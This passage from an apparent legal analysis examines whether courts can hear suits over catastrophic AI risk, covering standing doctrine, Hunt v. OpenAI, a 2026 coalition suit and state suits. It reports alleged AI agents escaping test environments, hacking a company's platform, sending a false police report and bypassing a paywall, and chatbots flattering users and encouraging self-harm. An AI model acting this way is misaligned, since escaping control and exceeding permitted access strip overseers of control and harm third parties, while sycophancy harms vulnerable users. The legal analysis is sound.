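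Neither phrase mentions how bad the harm would be, but some appeal judges have considered it. In *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), the federal appeals court in New York let a man challenge the use of sick cattle for food because he feared catching the human form of mad cow disease. The judges reasoned that the more severe the possible harm, the lower the probability a claimant must show. This reasoning is close to the German principle and would help anyone suing over extinction. But *Baur* is older than *Clapper*, and the Supreme Court has not adopted *Baur*'s sliding scale.

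### One chance in 200,000

The most useful number for a claimant comes from a case about the ozone layer. The EPA had let farmers keep using some methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages ozone, letting through more of the radiation that causes skin cancer. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the agency had allowed too much.

The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, first dismissed the case because it considered the yearly risk to NRDC's members trivial. Then the agency's own expert explained that a yearly figure was not practical, and that lifetime risk was the better measure. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the judges changed their minds. The industry group on the agency's side put each person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 200,000,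 and the agency put it at 1 in 129,000. The judges held that this was enough for standing. (NRDC then lost the case itself, because the international decisions it relied on were not enforceable law.)

If a court accepted a 1% risk that AI will kill everyone during their lifetimes, each person's risk would be 2,000 times the ozone figure of 1 in 200,000. The AI risk is also one of death, whereas the ozone figure was for nonfatal cancer. NRDC's expert expected the extra methyl bromide to cause more than 10 deaths. Ten deaths among roughly 300 million Americans is a risk of about 1 in 30 million each, which is 300,000 times smaller than 1%.

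On these numbers alone, a claimant over AI should have no trouble, but the AI figure would be harder to defend. The EPA's expert had built the model that both sides used, so they were arguing about whether the risk was 1 in 129,000 or 1 in 200,000. Nobody has a comparable model for AI. The 1% would be one person's judgement, and the defendant would call other experts who put the risk near zero.

The other difference is how the risk is spread. NRDC had nearly half a million members, and the judges inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer because of the rule. Each member's risk was tiny and largely independent of the others', so the chance that at least one would fall ill was above 90%. Extinction would instead kill all the members together. If there is a 1% chance that everyone dies, an association of half a million people can expect 5,000 deaths on average, but there is a 99%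 chance that none of its members will die, however many it has. A judge who wants a substantial probability that somebody will be harmed could therefore find standing in the ozone case and refuse it in the AI case, even though each person's risk is far greater in the AI case.

This seems a poor reason to turn a claimant away, since a person who faces a 1% risk of death is no safer because everyone else would die too. But it follows naturally from what the judges said. They also expressly declined to decide whether standing should depend on numbers, so the 1 in 200,000 is an example of a sufficient risk, not a threshold.

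The same court became more cautious a year later, when the consumer group Public Citizen challenged a safety standard for tyre-pressure warnings in cars, arguing that it left drivers at greater risk of accidents. Before deciding on standing, the D.C. Circuit (2007) asked for more evidence of both a substantially increased risk and a substantial probability of harm once that increase was included. In 2008 it ruled that Public Citizen had not met these requirements. Sturkie and Logan (2011) studied four such cases from November 2006 to January 2008 and found that the court's approach varied with the type of case. They also noted that David Sentelle, who became the court's chief judge in 2008, had repeatedly criticised increased-risk claims.

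*Clapper* did not overrule the ozone decision. Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent cited that decision as an example of courts accepting probable injuries, but the majority did not endorse it. A claimant can still rely on the ozone decision, most safely in Washington and for a danger that an agency has already measured.

### A danger that everyone shares

Defendants often add that a claimant whose complaint is the same as everybody else's has only a "generalised grievance", which federal courts will not hear. Claimants have a much better answer to this objection than to the objection that the harm is improbable.

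The rule is meant to stop lawsuits by people who want the government to obey the law but have no more at stake than other citizens do. In 1974, for example, the Supreme Court refused to let a group of citizens challenge members of Congress for holding commissions in the military reserves. The Constitution may well forbid these commissions, but they affected the people who sued only by offending their sense of how government should work.

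A physical injury is different, however many people suffer it. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court said that a harm can be both widely shared and concrete, and gave the example of a mass accident for which many people could sue. It repeated the point in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), adding that each victim of such an accident suffers a harm of their own. The number of victims therefore doesn't weaken any one victim's claim, and the same should hold for a catastrophe that injures everyone in the world.

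A claimant should therefore describe what might happen to her. "AI threatens humanity" sounds like a grievance about public policy, while "this company's system may kill me" describes a personal injury. The injury is still personal even if eight billion other people could make the same claim. The judges who dismissed *Juliana* accepted this reasoning for floods and water shortages but were less willing to accept it for the end of the nation.

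Some judges will remain uneasy, because a claim that anyone could bring would give one claimant and one judge power over a decision that affects everyone. That concern is more about what a court can order than about whether the claimant has an injury. Taken too far, it would also have the odd result that people could sue a company for endangering a single street but not for endangering the planet.

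### Proving the risk

Climate claimants had unusually good evidence. The IPCC's reports combine thousands of studies, and governments approve the summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for a government to dispute them in court. The reports also explain how emissions cause warming, drawing on decades of measurements, and state how uncertain each estimate is. The official summary of *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007) begins with "respected scientific opinion" about rising temperatures. The judges could disagree about the law without first deciding whether the planet was warming.

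The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent for AI, and a claimant would use it. It shows that a serious group of experts considers loss of control a possibility worth studying, which answers the charge that the claimant has merely imagined the danger. But governments do not approve its text, and a defendant could quote its passages on disagreement among experts.

Surveys give only rough estimates of the risk from AI. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while forecasters with strong records on other questions put it at 0.38%. Even the lowest of these estimates is 760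 times the risk in the ozone case. But the highest is about 26 times the lowest, whereas the two sides' estimates in the ozone case differed by a factor of about one and a half.

Surveys also show only what people believe. Since December 2023, the federal rule on expert witnesses has expressly required whoever calls an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% would have to explain how she arrived at that figure, and many could not. She would be a stronger witness on narrower matters, such as what the defendant's system did in a particular test and whether anyone knows how to prevent that behavior.

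The developers' own warnings are better evidence in some ways. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Under the American rules, a claimant can generally use a company's own statements against it without a hearsay objection. The warnings also partly reverse the problem in the collider case, where nearly all the insiders agreed that their machine was safe. Insiders have less obvious reason to exaggerate the danger of their own product, though a warning can also advertise how powerful it is. A company's lawyers would reply that the statement gives no probability and concerns AI in general, while the claimant has to show a danger from this company's conduct.

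Developers and outside evaluators have also documented incidents in which AI systems acted outside the limits set for them.

The combined evidence is much stronger than anything the collider's opponents had, and it should be enough to show that the fear is reasonable. It is much weaker than the climate evidence on how the harm would come about and how likely it is. A claimant might not need to prove all of this at the start, since the *Oposa* children did not have to. But judges need not accept speculation, and many would consider a prediction of human extinction speculative.

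### The extinction evidence in Musk v. OpenAI

The most prominent AI trial so far shows that a case can easily proceed without any of this evidence. In 2024 Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, sued the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. He said they had taken about $38 million from him for a charity and then turned the charity into a business. According to Geo News' *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he also accused the company of failing to put safety first.

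In Musk's suit against OpenAI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reasonably refused to hear testimony about the risk that AI would cause human extinction. The trial concerned breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which depend on what the founders promised, what they did with the money and who profited. Whether OpenAI broke its promises is a separate question from whether its AI is dangerous. Musk could argue that safety was part of the charity's purpose, but he did not need to prove how likely extinction was to show that the founders had abandoned that purpose. The testimony might also have frightened jurors into deciding the case on something other than the promises.

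On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue, and the judge said there was substantial evidence that he had missed the deadline, according to Lyn's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI over nonprofit claims* (2026). His lawyer said he would appeal.

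The exclusion of the extinction testimony is therefore a weak precedent for excluding such evidence from other cases. The testimony was irrelevant to a dispute about a charity's money, but it would be relevant if a claimant asked a court to stop a dangerous system, because the danger would be part of her claim. The judge would then have to decide whether the experts' methods were reliable enough to admit their testimony.

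## Lawsuits already brought to restrain AI developers

Musk's case was about a charity's money, but other plaintiffs have asked courts to restrain AI companies by arguing that the technology is dangerous. The early attempts failed quickly. In *Cousart v. OpenAI*, a proposed class action in San Francisco, the plaintiffs mainly complained that OpenAI had trained its models on personal information taken from the internet without permission. They wanted compensation and court-ordered safeguards, and they filled their complaint with warnings about AI's risks to humanity. Judge Vince Chhabria accepted that AI might well raise grave concerns for society, but he reminded the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting" and dismissed the complaint on 24 May 2024.

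Chhabria objected to the "policy grievances" in the complaint and made no finding about how dangerous AI is. The plaintiffs were internet users suing over their own data, so the case would probably have settled nothing about future people even if it had continued. Still, a federal judge in Hawaii quoted his remark sixteen months later.

### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii who had worked on AI policy for several years, sued OpenAI in May 2025 and represented himself. He wanted the federal court to stop the company from offering its products in Hawaii until it could show it had comprehensive safety measures. He brought five claims under state law: public nuisance, breach of the public trust, and three claims that the product was dangerous. Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), on 17 September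 2025 because Hunt lacked standing.

Hunt had cited warnings from AI experts and OpenAI's leaders, but most of the harms he listed were economic and social. He said AI could eliminate professional jobs, disrupt tourism, misrepresent Hawaiian culture and spread misinformation. Otake went through these claims one by one, emphasising words such as "could", "may" and "potential", and concluded under *Clapper* that the harms were too speculative. She did not discuss extinction, but a judge who finds job losses too speculative is unlikely to be more receptive to claims about extinction without much better evidence.

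She also held that Hunt had not shown a personal injury, because he did not explain how AI would affect him differently from other residents. That reasoning is slightly too strict, given what the Supreme Court has said about mass accidents, and she did not consider the alternative test of "substantial risk". Neither point would have helped Hunt, because he wrote almost entirely about what might happen to Hawaii rather than to him.

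He argued that his expertise in AI safety and his years of advocacy gave him a stake. Otake found no federal authority supporting this argument and some against it. One case she cited, *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), is closer to the subject than her order suggests. A computer expert had challenged what he said was an American policy of launching nuclear missiles on a computerised warning of attack. The Ninth Circuit told him that his professional insight was irrelevant and that he needed a personal stake in the outcome.

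On redress, OpenAI pointed out that its competitors could go on offering similar systems in Hawaii. Hunt replied that OpenAI dominated the market, and cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* to argue that an order against a major contributor is enough. Otake distinguished that case much as the *Juliana* majority had, because Congress had given Hunt no procedural right. Hunt's proposed order was also weak as a response to catastrophic risk, because it would have kept OpenAI's products out of one state while the company went on building more powerful ones in California, and an engineered virus or an uncontrolled system could still reach Hawaii.

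Hunt based his public trust claim on the same part of Hawaii's constitution as the young plaintiffs in *Navahine*, who had sued a state department and obtained a settlement from the state the year before. That part requires the state and its subdivisions to conserve natural resources, and Otake held that it places no duties on a private company. Hunt answered that government bodies in Hawaii use OpenAI's systems, but he had not sued any of them. Otake dismissed the claim permanently.

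Otake let him rewrite the other four claims by 8 October 2025, without adding parties or new kinds of claim. She thought he could conceivably describe an injury that met the test. She did not rule on OpenAI's further argument that the whole subject is a political question.

### What changes in a state court

Hunt's arguments suggest that he chose the wrong court. He cited decisions in which, he said, Hawaii's Supreme Court had accepted technical expertise and long involvement in an issue as grounds for standing. Otake, without disputing his reading, said that anyone who sues in federal court must meet the stricter federal test.

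The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989) that Article III's restriction to "cases" and "controversies" does not bind state courts, even when they apply federal law. California's constitution has no equivalent clause, so the state's legislature and voters can decide in each statute who may sue.

A defendant can sometimes move a case from a state court to a federal one, for instance when the two sides come from different states. OpenAI could probably have moved Hunt's case this way. But a federal judge who finds that the plaintiff in such a case lacks standing has to send it back to the state court instead of dismissing it, so a finding that Hunt lacked standing would only have delayed the case.

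### The coalition suit of November 2026

The most ambitious suit so far is in a state court. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, filed their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) in San Francisco Superior Court. Public Citizen is the consumer group that sued over tyre-pressure warnings, and Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two belonging to SpaceX, whose AI division now trades as SpaceX Super Intelligence. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads the plaintiffs' lawyers.

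The groups open their complaint by alleging that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into another company's platform. They say OpenAI noticed only days later. They also allege that AI agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia.

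No court has made findings about any of these allegations, but the evidence for the July attack hardly depends on the groups' word. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, notes that OpenAI acknowledged the attack, that the victim, Hugging Face, published its own account, and that outside researchers examined what the agents had done. For the other incidents, the complaint cites press reports. The incidents also differ a good deal in seriousness. Getting past a paywall, for example, falls short of a loss of human control.

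The groups then quote the defendants' own words, citing Sam Altman's remark in 2015 that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate last year of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite the registration statement for Anthropic's planned share offering, in which they say the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

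Some of these statements are stronger evidence than others. Altman added that there would be great companies in the meantime, so his remark sounds more like a dark joke than a forecast. Amodei's 25% covers bad outcomes in general, not just extinction. The registration statement may be the most useful, because a company can be liable to investors for misstating its risks, but lawyers list every danger they can think of in such documents, mainly to protect the company from later complaints.

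The groups bringing the suit have not publicized any claim based on the rights of future generations. In a press release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, the chief executive of Heat Initiative says her group joined the suit to protect children's "entire future", and Platkin speaks of technology with the potential to exterminate the human race. The announcement comes closest to mentioning people not yet born when it refers to children now alive. Invoking the rights of future generations would gain the groups little, because California's law requires plaintiffs to show a loss of their own.

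### Lost money or property

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law, even one the plaintiff could not sue under directly. In 1998, the California Supreme Court let an anti-smoking organisation sue a chain of shops for selling cigarettes to children, although private parties could not sue under the criminal statute it relied on. Private plaintiffs can get an injunction or their own money back, but not damages. A judge may also act against someone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so in principle she can act before any harm occurs.

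Until 2004, anyone could use this law on behalf of the public, much as any Filipino citizen can enforce environmental laws today. Some lawyers exploited this by threatening small businesses over trivial violations and collecting settlements. Voters responded with Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the challenged practice.

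In one respect, this test is harder to meet than Article III's. HackerNoon's *The OpenAI Case* reproduces a defence brief from an earlier dispute over whether OpenAI had denied the plaintiffs "license, permission, and recognition". The brief quotes *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), in which the California Supreme Court called standing under the Unfair Competition Law "substantially narrower" than federal standing. A reasonable fear of death might satisfy a federal judge if the risk were large enough, but it wouldn't count under the California law because the claimant has lost no money. The loss can be small, however. The plaintiffs in *Kwikset* had bought locks wrongly labelled as made in the United States, and the court accepted that people who would not otherwise have bought them had lost money.

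The four groups did not buy a defective product. According to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*, they say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that each company's models threaten. This follows the leading case closely. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association objected to an insurer's policy of discouraging referrals to doctors outside its network. Its staff had spent some 200 to 250 hours advising doctors and responding to the policy. The California Supreme Court held that staff time of this kind can count as lost money or property if two conditions hold:

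- The organisation spent the time responding to a practice that threatened its mission.
- It did not spend the time on the lawsuit itself or on preparing for it.

Each group will therefore have to produce records showing what it gave up. If Heat Initiative took two employees off a social media campaign to write advice for parents on AI agents, their salaries for that time would probably count, but the fee for a lawyer who researched this complaint would not. The Alliance for Secure AI may have more trouble than the others, since its name suggests that working on AI risk is its ordinary business. That may not matter much, because a case can usually go ahead if one plaintiff qualifies.

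The groups must also connect the spending to the practice they want to stop. Hours spent responding to the July attack support a claim about systems that hack, but they support a claim about superintelligence less well, because nobody has built it yet and the companies will say that the groups spent money because they feared a future harm. The U.S. Supreme Court used the same reasoning in *Clapper* and again in the mifepristone case of 2024.

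That second decision is more useful to the companies. Proposition 64 states that voters intended to stop suits by people who have no injury under the standing requirements of the United States Constitution. In deciding *Aetna* in 2023, the California Supreme Court drew partly on federal cases about organisations that divert their resources, and a year later the U.S. Supreme Court read those cases narrowly. A defendant could argue that California's test should become stricter too. The argument is reasonable, but a trial judge in San Francisco has to follow *Aetna*, and only the California Supreme Court can change it. That court also relied on the statute's own wording about lost money, which the federal ruling does not affect.

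### Five practices and a public nuisance

If the groups have standing, they need to show that the companies are doing something unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful in their complaint, some of which are harder to prove than others.

| Practice | Available evidence | Likely difficulty |
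|---|---|---|
| Letting AI systems improve themselves | The companies' statements about using AI in AI research | No obvious statute forbids it |
| Developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence | Executives' warnings | The harm depends on systems that do not exist yet |
| Deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks | Warnings about biological weapons and cyberattacks | Nobody can measure the risk well |
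| Deploying systems that hack other people's computers | The July attack and the later incidents | The company may not have intended or known of the hacking |
| Deploying systems that can escape control | Agents that left their test environments | Some were still in testing, so a company may deny having deployed them |

Hacking is the most promising of the five because it is already a crime. But California's computer crime statute applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, and OpenAI did not discover the July attack until afterwards. The groups could reply that a company that releases agents after several such incidents knows what the agents are likely to do, and each new incident would strengthen that argument.

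The groups rely on public nuisance, which Mike Smith also alleges in New Zealand. Under California's civil code, public nuisance includes anything that is injurious to health or obstructs the free use of property. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the groups accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including their computers. Hacking a server would fairly easily count as such interference.

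California normally requires the special injury that Smith may have to show, such as a shopkeeper's losses when someone blocks the road outside. The four groups may be able to avoid this rule because public nuisance is also a minor crime in California. They can therefore call it an unlawful business practice, and would then have to show only that they lost money or property. The companies will probably object that this makes the special injury rule pointless. The cigarette case is a fair answer to that objection, although it predates Proposition 64.

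A nuisance claim also makes the executives' warnings more relevant. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. An AI company whose chief executive has publicly put the chance of a very bad outcome at one in four can't easily claim that it didn't know of the risk.

The comparison fails on harm, because by the time of that trial lead paint had been on the walls for decades and children were still swallowing it. Judges can stop a nuisance before it happens, but they traditionally want strong proof that it will happen. Some courts also dislike using nuisance law against products at all. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment over opioid painkillers because it thought the state was using nuisance law to regulate a lawful product.

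### The freeze

According to Hetzscholdt, the groups want the court to forbid each defendant to develop or deploy any system more capable than the best one it had on 12 November 2026. They also want a ban on research into more capable AI that AI systems carry out or direct on their own. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would remain available as they are. According to HeadTopics, the freeze would last until safety measures catch up.

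This order avoids two problems in earlier cases. Hunt sued only one company, so its rivals could continue. The coalition has sued five of the leading developers, though a Chinese company could still go ahead. The *Juliana* plaintiffs also asked for a national energy plan, whereas the coalition is asking for an order that stops the companies from doing something, which courts routinely issue.

The freeze would be hard to apply. A new model might be better than its predecessor at mathematics and worse at writing code, and the judge would have to decide whether it is "more capable". Companies also repair security flaws by training their models further, which tends to improve the models in other ways. Ending the freeze would be harder still, because a judge would have to decide when safety measures had caught up, though experts disagree about this, and each company would return to court with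 every new safeguard. The Ninth Circuit expected the same kind of supervision in *Juliana* and refused to begin it.

California judges aren't bound by that refusal, but under a similar state doctrine they may decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a claim would require them to settle complex economic policy or do a regulator's work. The companies will very likely invoke this doctrine. They can add that California's legislature has already considered the danger and chosen to require disclosure. Since January 2026, a state law has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but it does not stop them from building anything. The groups can fairly answer that the law doesn't permit developers to create a risk just because it requires them to disclose it.

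A narrower order would be much easier to defend. The judge could forbid the companies to test agents with hacking skills on any computer that can reach the internet, or require an outside inspection of the test environment first. Either order would follow from the July attack, and she could check whether a company had obeyed. Such an order would still not satisfy people who fear superintelligence. Hetzscholdt takes much the same view, finding the evidence of control problems substantial but the case for this injunction considerably harder to make.

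Some of the defendants' leaders might mind losing less than expected. Altman, Amodei and Musk have all voiced support for an industry-wide slowdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. But competitors who agree to produce less may break antitrust law, and Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of an illegal agreement to slow down. A court order binding all five would give them a lawful reason to slow down, which they say they cannot safely do alone. None of them has said it would welcome such an order.

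As of 13 November no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled. Meta declined to comment, and the others did not immediately reply to reporters. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so the first answers may not come before mid-December. The companies will probably first ask the judge to dismiss the case on the complaint alone. She would then have to assume that the alleged facts are true, as the Philippine court did in *Oposa*, and the argument will be about standing and the limits of nuisance. The companies will find it hard to move the case to federal court, since most of them are headquartered in California and the groups rely on state law.

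### Florida's suit

State governments have sued as well, and they don't need to show that they lost any money. Florida became the first on 1 June 2026, when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman personally in a Highlands County court. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither. Uthmeier alleges that the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children dependent on it. He is suing under the state's consumer protection act and for public nuisance, and he wants the court to end these practices in Florida. Before suing, he had begun a criminal inquiry into whether ChatGPT played any part when a gunman opened fire at Florida State University in 2025. The company denies any connection to the attack.

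This case was initially about the harm a product does to its users. In September Uthmeier asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a much broader request. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the judge had not ruled on this motion by mid-November.

The motion is weakly connected to the original complaint, which Uthmeier filed more than a month before the July attack. Judges usually grant interim orders to protect a claim already before them. If ChatGPT misled parents in Florida, a judge could order warnings or better age checks, but her grounds for controlling research in San Francisco are less obvious. Uthmeier may have to expand his complaint to cover the more recent incidents. The request for outside oversight seems more workable than a freeze, because an independent evaluator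 could assess the technical questions and report to the court.

After Florida's motion, an OpenAI spokesman said the company had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. His statement does not show that the motion caused the pause, since he did not say Florida had prompted it and the company was dealing with several incidents of its own that month. A company that has stopped voluntarily can argue in court that no order is necessary, but judges tend to distrust that argument when the company is free to start again, and OpenAI has said it intends to resume training.

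### The eight states

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, in what Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes as a coordinated effort. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate human compassion so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. The legal grounds are again consumer protection and public nuisance. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and says it would prefer rules for the whole industry.

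Most of the states' demands would change ChatGPT or punish OpenAI for past conduct. But they also ask the courts to stop the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show they are aligned with human values (Free Press Journal, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*). This would put the burden of proof on OpenAI to show that its next model was safe, whereas Hunt had to show that a disaster was coming.

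A company could hardly know how to comply with this demand, because researchers have no agreed test of whether a model is aligned with human values, and people do not share one set of values to test it against. A judge would have a broad goal but no standard for measuring success, which is the problem that troubled the *Juliana* majority. The demand also has little to do with most of the allegations, since a chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager is harmful even if it cannot write its own successor.

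The consumer protection claims are stronger. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the newsletter Platformer, says that the states are using a strategy that won $942 million from Meta. It adds that 42 attorneys general took part in the litigation against Meta in 2023, and that seven of the eight now suing OpenAI are Republicans. If the cases settle, as such cases often do, the states may well accept money and better protection for children and drop the demand about self-improving models, since it would be the easiest to give up.

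### Why a state can sue where a citizen cannot

The attorneys general avoid the question that defeated Hunt. Florida's consumer protection act lets the state's legal department enforce it in the public interest. Uthmeier only had to determine that the suit would serve that interest, and he doesn't have to name a Floridian whom OpenAI is about to injure. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state's attorney general could likewise bring the coalition's claims without showing that anyone had lost money.

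Public officials have always been able to sue over a public nuisance without showing a special injury. Public nuisance began as an offence against the Crown, so officials were the natural people to prosecute it. The special injury requirement exists to stop a thousand neighbours from each suing over the same blocked road, which is not a problem when one official sues for everybody.

States also have an older power to sue for the well-being of their residents, which lawyers call *parens patriae*, or parent of the country. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), fumes from two smelters in Tennessee were destroying forests and crops across the border. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Georgia and said that a state has an interest in its land and air "independent of and behind the titles of its citizens". In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), it extended the same idea to residents'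 health and economic welfare. The state must be pursuing an interest of its own, and can't be just a nominal party to a private dispute. Danger from a technology that companies build in California and sell everywhere would fit *Tennessee Copper* fairly well, although Georgia could show damage that had already happened.

None of the nine states currently needs this power, because each has sued in its own courts under its own statutes. Florida's complaint expressly disclaims any federal claim. A state is not a citizen of any state, so OpenAI can't move a case to federal court under the usual rule for disputes between citizens of different states. Article III is therefore unlikely to matter unless a case raises a federal question.

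A state seems to be the best available representative for people not yet born, because its interest in its land and people does not end with the present generation. The Georgia ruling protected forests that would have outlived everyone involved in the case. No attorney general has made that argument about AI. The people who brought the nine suits are mostly elected officials whose voters are worried about chatbots, and they sued on behalf of consumers and children who are alive now. Future residents depend on whether an attorney general decides their interests are worth pursuing, and on what she is willing to give up in a settlement.

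## Five possible claims for future people over AI, tested step by step

In the suits against AI companies so far, no plaintiff has asked a court to protect people not yet born, and legal scholars have written little about how such a suit might go. Alemanno (2024), in *Protecting Future People's Future*, says it is urgent to protect future generations from dangers beyond the environment and climate, but he focuses mainly on how public authorities make decisions. Nobody has filed the five claims below, and most of the reasoning applies existing rules to facts that no court has considered. Each claim needs a plaintiff whom the court will hear, a duty, proof of the danger and a workable remedy. The court's order must also reach the companies that build the most capable systems.

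### Young Germans complain that the law on AI is too weak

A group of German teenagers lodges a constitutional complaint modelled on the 2021 climate case. They have much better evidence than the woman who feared the particle collider, and in Germany it would not count against them that everyone else faces the same danger.

The duty to protect life would probably not be enough, because the Constitutional Court reviews compliance with it leniently and rules on AI already exist. The teenagers would do better to argue, as the climate complainants did, that weak rules now will force drastic restrictions on them later. That argument relied on a carbon budget, so they need a substitute for the budget.

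Computing power is the obvious candidate because it already appears in binding law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But this threshold is meant to identify models that need closer attention. It is not an estimate of how much computing the world can safely do, and one company's training run does not use up another's allowance. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing.

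Parliament could instead set a budget for risk. Suppose a statute allowed AI to add at most 1% to the chance of a catastrophe this century, and present practice added 0.1% a year. The budget would run out in about ten years, and the next generation could add almost no further risk. This calculation resembles the one for carbon, except that nobody can measure the 0.1% and risk doesn't build up as carbon dioxide does. Carbon dioxide emitted in 2026 will still be warming the planet in 2036, but a dangerous experiment that ends harmlessly may leave a later parliament nothing to make up for.

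Some consequences do build up. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine what it can do), anyone can copy them and no later law can recall the copies. The best version of the complaint starts from there:

1. Weak rules let developers publish, or fail to protect, models that could help a small group make biological weapons.
2. Copies spread, and nobody can retrieve them.
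3. By 2035 the state can protect its residents only by monitoring who uses powerful computers, what biologists study and what people send one another.
4. A complainant aged 16 in 2026 would be 25 by then. She would lose much of her privacy and freedom of research, and could hardly object, because the danger would justify the restrictions.
5. The present law therefore already endangers her freedom, and parliament must act while milder rules would still work.

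In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument about technology in general. He suggested that if mass destruction became easy enough, only extremely extensive surveillance and policing might prevent it.

The third step is the weak one, because nobody knows how many models, or how capable, would make such monitoring necessary. In their editorial for *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (2022), Tremmel, Clover and Rutsche compare climate change to a ship approaching a cliff in fog, because people know what the crash would be like but not exactly when it will come. They compare AI to a ship entering the Bermuda Triangle, whose crew know that others have vanished there but not why. The German judges were able to work with an uncertain estimate of the carbon budget, but they would have far more trouble if they didn't know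 what the budget was supposed to measure.

The complaint also lacks a legal limit that would make the later restrictions compulsory, as the Paris temperature goal did in 2021. No statute sets a maximum risk from AI, and the constitution's environmental clause, Article 20a, hardly covers the danger. It protects animals and the natural foundations of life, and an engineered virus that killed only people might harm neither. The teenagers could argue that an uncontrolled AI system might destroy the environment too, but they would then have to prove that danger as well as the danger to people.

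The duty to protect life is the nearest substitute. If the danger became concrete by 2035, this duty would require the state to act. But the state could choose how, so the teenagers could not show that any particular restriction was legally unavoidable.

### The AI Act and the EU courts

Even a sympathetic German court could not do much, because most of the relevant law comes from the EU. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission enforces those duties. The Act also generally stops member states from adding their own restrictions on the development and sale of AI systems unless it expressly allows them, so the Bundestag has limited room to do what the teenagers want. The Constitutional Court does not normally test EU legislation against German basic rights while the EU offers comparable protection,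 so the teenagers would have to turn to the EU courts.

An individual can ask those courts to annul legislation only if it is of "direct and individual concern" to her. The Court of Justice defined individual concern in 1963, when Plaumann, a German importer of clementines, challenged a customs duty decision. The claimant must have attributes or circumstances that set her apart from everyone else, as if the measure had been addressed to her. Plaumann failed because anyone could take up importing clementines.

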